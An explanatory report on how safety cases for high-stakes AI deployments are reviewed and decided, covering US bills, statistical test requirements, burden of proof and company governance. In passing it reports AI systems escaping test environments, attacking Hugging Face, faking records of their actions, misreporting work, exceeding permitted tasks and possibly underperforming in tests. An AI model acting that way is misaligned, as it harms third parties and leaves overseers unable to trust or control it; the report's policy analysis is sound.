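# Certifying or Blocking High-Stakes AI Deployments: How Boards, Agencies, Courts and Legislatures Decide on a Safety Case

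## What it means to certify or block an AI deployment

Certifying an AI deployment means formally deciding that a system is safe enough to use, and blocking one means refusing, delaying, restricting or suspending that use. Deployment includes public release, release to selected customers and use inside the developer's own company, so the decision can arise long before the public hears of a model. At present the developer usually makes it alone. Proposals to change that would give a say to a committee of the company's board, a government agency, a court or a legislature, and sometimes to several at once.

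A deciding body can approve a deployment, block it, or approve it with conditions. It might allow release to only fifty customers, or for only six months, or only after the developer cuts off the model's access to the internet. Conditions matter because a system that is safe when trained staff use it behind a firewall may be unsafe when other people use it.

### The safety case

Ideally, the deciding body has a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, adapted the idea from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. In their account, a safety case has four parts. The objectives are the system's safety requirements, such as a ceiling on the risk of a certain kind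 of accident. The arguments explain why the system meets those requirements, and the evidence, such as test results and expert assessments, supports the arguments. The scope is the conditions under which the case holds: who can use the system, in what ways and with which safeguards.

In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the test results, taken together, show that the system is safe enough. Test results or a checklist of good practices are not sufficient on their own, and the system counts as unsafe until the developer has given that explanation.

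Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use, while a second AI system watches for misuse and alerts staff. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The supporting argument is that the model would be unable to do such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes capability tests, reports from outside testers and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to the model's capabilities. The case allows a margin for improvement after release and expires once the model has used up that margin, at which point the developer must write a new one. Buhl and colleagues show only the form of a safety case and do not claim that this one would be sufficient.

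In a basic review process, the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator decides. Sometimes a single regulator both reviews and decides. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, adds a way to send the case back. Either the reviewers, a "red team" that attacks the argument, or the decision-maker can reject the case and return it with comments. The developer then repairs the argument, runs more tests or gives up, so a deployment can fail without a formal refusal on record.

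Critics in older industries have argued that safety cases create false assurance because adequate ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. Safety cases are even harder to write for frontier AI. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet produce a full and correct one for a frontier system. Researchers did not know how to word the top-level claim or quantify confidence in an argument, and future models might deliberately underperform in tests. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues still found no stable scientific consensus in the field. A deciding body therefore has to act on an argument with known gaps, and its decision depends a good deal on who examines those gaps and who has the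 burden of proof.

### Certification, audits, licences and emergency orders

Certification is a decision about one system in one setting. It differs from an audit, a licence or an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a US federal bill, provides for those three but not for certification. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The legislative tracker LegiScan, in *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists six sponsors, three from each party.

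An audit checks whether a developer did what it committed to do. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a large developer to publish a framework, its own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to hire an outside party every year to audit its compliance. A developer could pass that audit and still release a dangerous model if the framework set the wrong danger thresholds. For a safety case, Buhl and colleagues also require the developer to justify the framework by showing that following it keeps the risk acceptable.

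A licence is a standing permission to carry on an activity, usually granted to a person or an organisation. The FRONTIER Act would license the private assessors that judge the largest developers' safety measures, which it calls independent verification organizations, but not the developers or their models. A proposal by Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, goes further. Her National AI Charter Act framework would require AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Licensing and certification can be hard to separate, since a licence to run one particular nuclear reactor is close to a certification of that reactor.

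An emergency order is a temporary response to a danger that is already close. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The government has to justify an emergency restriction, whereas in certification the developer has to justify the release. A model's safeguards may be poor long before any catastrophe is imminent, and the emergency power would not apply during that time. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make developers fix known weaknesses earlier.

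The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a requirement for developers to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks before or when they deploy it. It includes no requirement to obtain approval first.

The American AI Security Act comes much closer to certification. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026), developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally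 have to carry out its recommendations before deploying, but could deploy anyway if the government missed its deadline.

### Where US law stands in December 2026

US federal commitments are voluntary, and the federal bills are pending. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading companies agreed to a voluntary review arrangement in August and that the government kept its terms from the public. Six companies have signed the White House Accord, which is also nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*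 (Political Wire, 2026). Some states have gone further than Congress. California and New York require safety disclosures and incident reports, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

The FRONTIER Act has not reached a vote. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Her November 19 revisions would let stronger state laws stand and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, roughly the power Fathom had asked for. The full text was still unreleased ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes as of the *November 2026 US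 Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, its sponsors must reintroduce it. References to the FRONTIER Act below are to the July version.

### An invented application

The following application and all its numbers are invented. A developer asks to release a model that works inside its customers' computer systems. The model reads files, runs programs and repairs faults, mostly without a person approving each step. The feared failure is that, during a task, the model gets into a computer that neither the customer nor the developer has a right to use. Five reviewers examine the safety case.

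The four parts are easy to fill in. The objective is to keep the probability of such an entry below a set limit. The scope covers the kinds of customer, the model's accounts and tools, and the monitoring. The evidence comes mainly from trial runs in closed copies of customer networks. The argument has to show that the trial results apply to real networks, and most of the disagreement will be about whether they do.

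The fear has a basis in fact. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, includes a statement from one of the bill's sponsors, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin. She said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week and reached systems it was never meant to touch. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing in August for containment rules in the bill after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The Accord's signatories have also promised to announce controls against models entering systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

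### Five jobs

Someone has to set the standard, review the safety case, advise on what to do, decide, and hear appeals. One body can do all five jobs, as a company nearly does when it releases a model on its own authority, or a procedure can give each job to a different body. The table shows how the FRONTIER Act would divide the jobs, based on the bill's text and the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

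| Job | Question to settle | Who would do it under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | How safe is safe enough? | Congress, in the bill's definitions; a new Under Secretary of Commerce, by regulation |
| Reviewing | Does the evidence support the developer's claims? | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers only |
| Advising | What should the deciding body do? | Verifiers, when they refer an imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce; expert panels, on verifiers' licences only |
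| Deciding | May the deployment go ahead? | The developer, unless the Secretary suspends or restricts the model |
| Hearing appeals | Was the decision justified? | An administrative hearing, then the federal courts in Washington, D.C. |

Under the American AI Security Act, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, and the NSA would review the model and recommend changes. The NSA would in effect decide, because the model generally could not be released until those changes were made.

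The same people often review and advise, but these are different tasks. A reviewer of the invented application might report that the trial runs left out a common type of network. Recommending whether to refuse release for that reason, or to exclude customers who have such networks, is advice, and the decision comes after it. General risk management makes a similar distinction. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues follow, people first set the criteria for acceptable risk, then analyze likelihood and consequences, and then judge whether the risk is acceptable. One reason for that order is that people who choose the threshold after seeing the test results can choose one that the results meet.

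### Two ways to be wrong

A deciding body can err by releasing an unsafe system or by blocking a safe one. In the invented application, the first error leads to a break-in at a third party's computers. The second leaves customers with faults that the model would have repaired, and few of them will ever know that it could have helped. Officials who expect blame only for the visible error have a reason to block too much, while a developer that earns money only from release has a reason to favor releasing too much.

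Dividing the jobs changes how often each error occurs. Suppose 100 applications like the invented one cover 10 unsafe models and 90 safe ones, and any one body wrongly passes 30% of the unsafe models and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones. A single body then releases 3 unsafe models and blocks 9 safe ones. If a second body with the same error rates must also approve, and its mistakes are independent of the first body's, an unsafe model gets through only when both bodies pass it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. A safe model is blocked when either body rejects it, which happens 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the time.

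| Arrangement | Unsafe models released (of 10) | Safe models blocked (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Two bodies, either can approve | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Two bodies, both must approve | 0.9 | 17.1 |
| Both must approve, but they share flawed tests | 1.8 | 17.1 |
| Both must approve, with an appeal | 1.8 | 8.6 |

In the row with shared tests, the two bodies' misses are no longer independent. Half of each body's misses come from one flaw in the developer's trial runs, which both bodies rely on. Those 1.5 unsafe models pass both checks every time, so the second body catches far fewer than would be expected from its own record. This row is probably more realistic than the one above it, because reviewers of AI systems often have to use the developer's tests and the access the developer gives them. The calculations also leave out that reviewers may check less carefully when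 they know somebody else will check.

Suppose that every blocked developer appeals, and that the appeal body approves half of the wrongly blocked models and a tenth of the rightly blocked ones. Both errors are then less common than with a single body. Tightening or loosening a rule reduces one error but increases the other. Adding another body can reduce both, provided that it can tell safe models from unsafe ones on grounds that the earlier bodies missed.

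Deadlines also affect the balance between releasing unsafe models and blocking safe ones. Under the American AI Security Act, a model would be approved if the agency didn't decide in time, so an overworked agency would release unsafe models without judging them. The same backlog would block safe models if a missed deadline counted as refusal.

Requiring approval from two bodies instead of one prevents 2.1 unsafe releases and blocks 8.1 more safe models. The second approval is worth requiring only if an unsafe release does more harm than blocking about four safe models, which this arithmetic doesn't determine.

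## Setting the standard and the burden of proof

Suppose the invented model completes 10,000 trial runs without breaking into a computer. A reviewer can check the count, but can't pass or fail the safety case until someone decides how many break-ins are too many. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an organization with a risk threshold of 0.25. Its new system scores 0.18, so it considers the system acceptable. With a threshold of 0.15, the same tests would have led to a refusal. The organization approved the threshold itself, so a reviewer could do little more than compare two numbers.

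A deciding body also needs a burden of proof, which is the rule for what to decide when the evidence is too weak to show whether the system meets the standard. In the invented application, this rule determines the outcome.

### A public limit, then a technical test

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) divides certification into two stages. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs over which it applies. A statistical test then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound does not exceed δ. The EU's AI Act and the US government's voluntary risk framework both call for acceptable risk, but according to Levy and Perl, neither gives a number for it or a way to test against one.

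Engineers can't calculate δ, because it is a value judgment. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which reflects the accident rate a society will tolerate in exchange for mobility. For the invented application, suppose the authority sets δ at one unauthorized entry per 10,000 tasks.

The authority also has to fix the range of inputs, because a failure rate depends on what people ask the system to do. Levy and Perl cite research in which small formatting changes made language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. A developer free to choose the inputs could leave out the wordings that cause failures.

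If the authority publishes both choices before the test, the developer can work out how much testing it must do, and outsiders can repeat the test. Levy and Perl require only that the authority set δ publicly, by a process it can defend to the people affected. They found no major jurisdiction that had done this.

The technical test was designed for neural networks that classify inputs such as images. For one image, a program called RoMA makes many slightly altered copies and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, the tail of the curve gives the probability that an alteration will cause an error. A second program, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of images and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.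 Neither program needs access to the network's internal workings.

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic emergency braking system that must recognize pedestrians. They use aviation's limit for critical functions such as flight control, one failure per billion operating hours, and divide it among glare, scratched lenses and electronic noise according to how often a car would encounter each. They then describe how to alter the images, calculate the bound and compare it with δ. They report no measured failure rate, call the exercise a proof of concept, and leave certifying a real system to future work.

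A real system could hardly pass at that limit. Levy and Perl note that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 2.3 × 10^18 images, which would take about 73,000 years to process at a million images a second. They acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough.

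The method also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and it offers no formal guarantee when they don't. When researchers tested language models by introducing typing errors, the scores often didn't fit that curve. In one comparison, the method's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer. That is accurate enough for a limit of 5%, but an error of that size would be 17 times δ in the invented application.

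RoMA also covers only accidental variation in the inputs, not deliberate attacks, and random sampling can miss a small group of inputs on which a system fails badly. It is of little use for a model that works through long tasks on a customer's network, where the feared failure is an action rather than a wrong label. The two-stage design doesn't depend on RoMA, though. An authority could fix δ and have the developer count failures in trial runs.

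### Three kinds of standard

A legislature could set a standard without a numerical limit by requiring that a system's benefits outweigh its risks, or by naming a level of harm that the system must not cause. The July version of the FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches.

| Standard | Example | What a reviewer has to find | What stays open to argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | At most one unauthorized entry per 10,000 tasks | An upper bound on how often the failure happens | Whether the tests resemble real use |
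| Balance of benefits and risks | "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" | The probability and size of the benefits and of the catastrophic risks | How to compare lives, money and convenience |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A realistic way for the model to contribute to harm on that scale | How probable the harm must be to count |

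The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the licensed verifiers would use this definition as their benchmark.

The harm threshold determines which risks enter that balance. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault,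 extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

A harm threshold gives a reviewer a definite scenario to look for, but this one sets no minimum probability for that scenario. One reviewer could treat a one-in-a-million chance as material and another could dismiss it. The threshold also leaves out harm that accumulates across incidents. A hundred unrelated break-ins costing $20 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but none would meet the threshold. Buhl and colleagues avoided the first problem in their safety case sketch by attaching a yearly probability to their threshold of 1,000 deaths.

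The standards can give different results for the invented model. Suppose customers give it a million tasks a year, each worth $30 to them, and it breaks into an outside computer exactly once per 10,000 tasks. It meets the numerical limit, with 100 break-ins a year. An ordinary break-in costs the victim $50,000, far below the harm threshold, so the bill's balance excludes the resulting $5 million a year. Only a break-in that spreads and causes, say, $2 billion of damage would count. If one break-in in 10,000 spreads, the expected catastrophic loss is 100 × 0.0001 × $2 billion = $20 million a year, and the $30 million of benefits outweighs it. If one in 1,000 spreads, the loss is $200 million and the model fails. The trial runs contain no break-ins, so they can't show which rate of spread is right.

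A balance has an advantage over a fixed limit, since it can admit a risky model that is very useful and reject a less risky one that is of little use. Fathom also praised the bill for setting one public standard without writing a testing method into law. Verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke the license of one whose approvals turned out badly. But each verifier would propose its own measurements when it applied for a license. Two verifiers could agree on every test result and still reach opposite verdicts because they valued the benefits differently. A balance can also justify a large risk to people who receive none of the benefits, such as the owners of the computers that the invented model might enter.

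The bill would also have large developers identify their own thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department. Levy and Perl, by contrast, require someone other than the developer to set δ.

### How many clean runs are enough

With δ at 1 in 10,000, a record of 10,000 clean runs is not enough to show that a model meets the limit. A model that breaks in twice per 10,000 tasks on average, double the limit, would produce the same record about 14% of the time.

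If the probability of a break-in is p on every run and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. A reviewer who wants 95% confidence rules out every value of p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 10,000 runs, this upper bound is 0.0002995, or about 3 in 10,000. It is three times δ, so the case fails.

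To find how many clean runs would be enough, put δ in place of p and solve for n:

(1 − δ)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − δ) = 2.9957 / 0.000100005 ≈ 29,956

The developer therefore needs about 30,000 clean runs. For any small limit δ, the number required is close to 3/δ, so a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many runs. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials for limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Aviation's limit of one in a billion would require about 3 billion. The confidence level is also a choice, and at 99% the invented application would need about 46,000 runs.

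A test that allows no failures can block safe models. If the invented model's true rate is one break-in per 20,000 tasks, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 runs without one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) addresses this by fixing two error rates in advance, one for passing a bad system and one for failing a good system. For the invented application, passing the safer model 90% of the time while still failing a model at the limit 95% of the time takes about 255,000 runs, with up to 17 break-ins allowed.

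Developers can also invalidate the calculation by repeating the test. Suppose a model whose break-in rate is exactly at the limit breaks in during the test, and the developer makes a repair that doesn't work and starts again. Each attempt has a 5% chance of producing 30,000 clean runs, so ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one clean record. The reviewer therefore has to see the failed attempts too.

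*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for developers who want to check results during testing. It calculates an upper bound on the probability that the next run will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound remains valid however often developers check it and whenever they stop testing. It doesn't cover kinds of failure already seen, so a reviewer who relies on it also needs evidence that the developer's repairs work.

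### Why the calculation breaks down for rare catastrophes

The figure of 30,000 assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble real use. The developer might carry out all 30,000 runs in copies of just 50 customer networks. If break-ins depend mainly on how a network is set up, the developer has in effect tested 50 cases. The 95% upper bound is then about 6% of networks, which is far too high to show a rate of 1 in 10,000.

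More runs also won't help if the tests leave out the dangerous situation. Suppose one real task in 1,000 takes place on an old type of network, where the model breaks in during half of its tasks, and none of the test copies are of that type. The true rate is 5 in 10,000, five times the limit, but the test record will stay clean however long the developer continues. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes a partial remedy, which is to sort the tests into classes and weight the results by how often each class is expected to occur in real use. But a class with no tests has no results to weight. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

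When an agent fails every safety test, the number of attempts in deployment for which those results are reassuring depends on whether it can keep its progress after a failure. An agent could do this by, for example, saving a password in a file and finding it again during a later task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start an agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 runs. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can be 97.5% confident that its probability of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same confidence holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than in the tests, and the tests don't check this assumption.

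A developer with only 10,000 clean runs might also cite a monitoring system that catches nine break-ins out of ten. If the monitor catches the model's rare break-ins as reliably as it catches others, the developer can multiply 3 in 10,000 by one tenth to get 3 in 100,000, which is comfortably below δ. But the same unusual network could confuse both the model and the monitor. Unless someone has shown that the two safeguards fail independently, *R-BED* allows only the conclusion that they fail together no more often than the more reliable one fails. The bound then stays at 3 in 10,000, and the case fails.

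A developer cannot show from an operating record alone that the worst catastrophes are unlikely enough. Demonstrating that a system meets Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million per year would take about 30 million years of operation without such a catastrophe. The developer has to rely instead on an argument like the one in their sketch, that the model is incapable of such harm.

### The burden of proof

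The Challenger disaster shows the danger of shifting the burden of proof to the people who want to stop. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would be too stiff to seal. On the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, hot gas had leaked past the O-rings. But gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so the engineers couldn't prove that cold was the cause. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the company approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

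Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that the meeting the night before the launch had reversed the usual rule. Normally a contractor had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. The commission's 1986 report found that the people in the discussion had looked only at flights with O-ring damage, although better evidence was available. Every launch below 61°F had shown signs of damage, compared with 4 of 21 launches at or above that temperature. Under the usual rule, inconclusive data would have been enough to stop the launch, so nobody would have needed that comparison.

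The same thing can happen with the invented application. If the developer has the burden of proof, 10,000 runs without a break-in are too few, and the model stays blocked. If opponents have to prove that the model exceeds the limit, the same record gives them no evidence, and the release goes ahead. They would need four break-ins in 10,000 runs to prove it at 95% confidence, since a model exactly at the limit would have three or more about 8% of the time. Moving the burden thus changes the requirement for release from no break-ins in 30,000 runs to no more than three in 10,000, while δ stays the same.

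The main reason to put the burden on the developer is that it has the model, the test records and the money to run more tests. Opponents often have none of these, and a developer that benefits from their ignorance has little reason to investigate. The drawback is that some safe models will stay blocked for lack of evidence, especially those of small companies that can't afford the tests.

### Whether anyone can certify a changing system

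Some critics reject certification regardless of what limit is set or who bears the burden of proof. In *Certified Uncertain*, an essay for the Committee for Justice, Depp argues that no finite set of tests can show how a changing system will behave with every user, tool and setting. His main example is a security test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 with tens of thousands of AI agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate that the testers hadn't intended, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Outside investigators found that about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained successfully faked records of the agents' actions.

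Depp would use testing to find and correct problems throughout a system's life, without giving the government a veto before release. He argues that people learn much about a system's safety only by using it, and that a certificate would give customers false confidence while protecting large companies that can afford one. He borrows from drug manufacturing the principle that companies have to build quality into a product because testing can't add it afterwards.

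The faked records seriously weaken the calculation above, because a clean record means little if the model can alter it. The rest of the argument defeats only a certificate that claims safety in all circumstances, and a certificate can instead cover one version of the model, within the scope of its safety case and for a limited time. Levy and Perl's certificate applies only within the range of inputs that the authority fixed, and the developer has to repeat the test after any material update. They also propose a monitor that switches the system to a safe fallback when conditions leave that range. Depp himself says that drug approval manages uncertainty without removing it. He considers it too slow and restrictive to copy, but that doesn't make its logic unsound.

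Frequent updates are a harder problem. A developer that changes its model every week would need about 1.6 million clean runs a year if every change required a new test. Exempting small changes would reduce the number, but then someone has to decide which changes are small. The same question arises for transparency reports under the FRONTIER Act, which would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification."

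A conditional certificate can also produce the missing evidence. With its 10,000 clean runs, the invented developer might get permission for 20,000 closely monitored tasks for a few customers. If the failure rate were at the upper bound of 3 in 10,000, about six break-ins would be expected, costing $300,000 in total. If none happen and the model hasn't changed, the developer has its 30,000 clean runs, two thirds of them from real use. In the meantime, the deciding body has to accept a possible failure rate of three times δ, and the third parties whose computers could be broken into bear the risk. That may be tolerable when a break-in costs $50,000, but not when a failure could kill thousands of people. For failures that severe, the developer has to make its case before the first real task.

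## Choosing who decides: company boards, agencies or judges

The body that decides on a safety case should understand it and have nothing to gain from accepting or rejecting it. Few bodies meet both conditions. A developer's own staff know the model best, but their company earns money by releasing it. A federal judge has no stake in the release but may never have seen an AI safety test. The bodies also differ in power, as some can forbid a release while others can only delay it or withhold a certificate.

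### Company executives and boards

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the company's safety policy, decide what the company may develop or deploy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect on July 8, company experts first draft a Risk Report on Anthropic's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two officers then judge whether the assessment is adequate and make their decision. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect a majority of the directors.

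The officers need approval from both the board and the Trust only when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this requirement as additional oversight for special cases. But the officers also approve the report that makes the argument, so they could avoid needing that approval by making the report rely less on the comparison with rivals.

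The timing also limits outside influence. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the procedure doesn't require the board to approve it. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish after it recognizes a significantly greater risk, and staff can use the model in the meantime. Outside experts who review a Risk Report receive it within a week of when the board and the Trust do and have 30 days to comment, by which time the officers have already decided.

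Since April, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). Those powers help it learn about a danger, but to stop a release that the officers want, the trustees would have to act through the directors, who could overrule or replace the chief executive.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee can also delay a launch over safety concerns, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board that can stop its model* in 2024. This gives it a direct power over releases that Anthropic's Trust lacks, but it has to notice the problem before the launch.

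OpenAI also has an unusual rule that directors making safety and security decisions may consider only the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The rule is one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they allowed the company to restructure in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, considers it the most important of them. The rule gives directors a legal reason to resist commercial pressure, but it would be hard to enforce against a director who sincerely believed, or merely said, that releasing a profitable model served the mission.

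The procedure may soon change. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California and EU law, but kept the older framework as the foundation.

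The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to the basic review process for a safety case. Once a model reaches one of the company's danger thresholds, a governance body must find its safety case adequate before general release. The examples of such bodies in the February 2025 version were all internal councils, which can stop a release but are part of the company that wants it.

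### What a company has to gain

Suppose the developer of the invented model sells a million tasks a year at $10 each, earning $10 million. If the model breaks into computers at five times the limit, or 500 times a year, the computers' owners lose 500 × $50,000 = $25 million. The developer pays for those losses only if the owners trace the break-ins to the model and win in court. Executives who judge the release by the company's accounts could honestly consider it a success.

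Companies sometimes block their own models. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. The invented application raises the same fear that a model will exceed its authority. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model hadn't quite met the company's bar.

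OpenAI gave up a major product launch, which is evidence that a company can act against its short-term interest. But it had set the standard, run the tests and judged the result itself, and Rai does not attribute the decision to a board committee. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The company had strengthened its protections and considered them sufficient. Both decisions may have been right, but no outside body had to agree with either.

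Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a similar example in a reply to critics, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but gave them only to selected partners until June, when stronger cybersecurity safeguards were ready. Amodei thinks this probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. A regulator might have ordered the same kind of conditional release, but here the company chose the conditions and when they ended.

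Competition makes such restraint harder. Before February 2026, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now commits to delaying its most capable models if it has clear evidence that it leads all other developers, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable models can make good safety arguments and its own safeguards are weaker. It says it may pause in other cases but doesn't promise to. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

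This argument has some force in the invented application. If the developer withholds its model, customers might buy a rival model that breaks in twice as often, and break-ins would rise from 100 a year to 200. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, none will withhold its model. Anthropic itself concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether all frontier developers' safety arguments are adequate.

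A board may also be unable to use its formal authority in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The dispute wasn't over a particular release, but directors who block a model that employees and investors want could face the same pressure.

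### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which would strengthen the checks inside companies. The National Law Review describes four layers of controls and audits. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the companies later agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force.

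| Layer | What it does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | December 31, 2026 |
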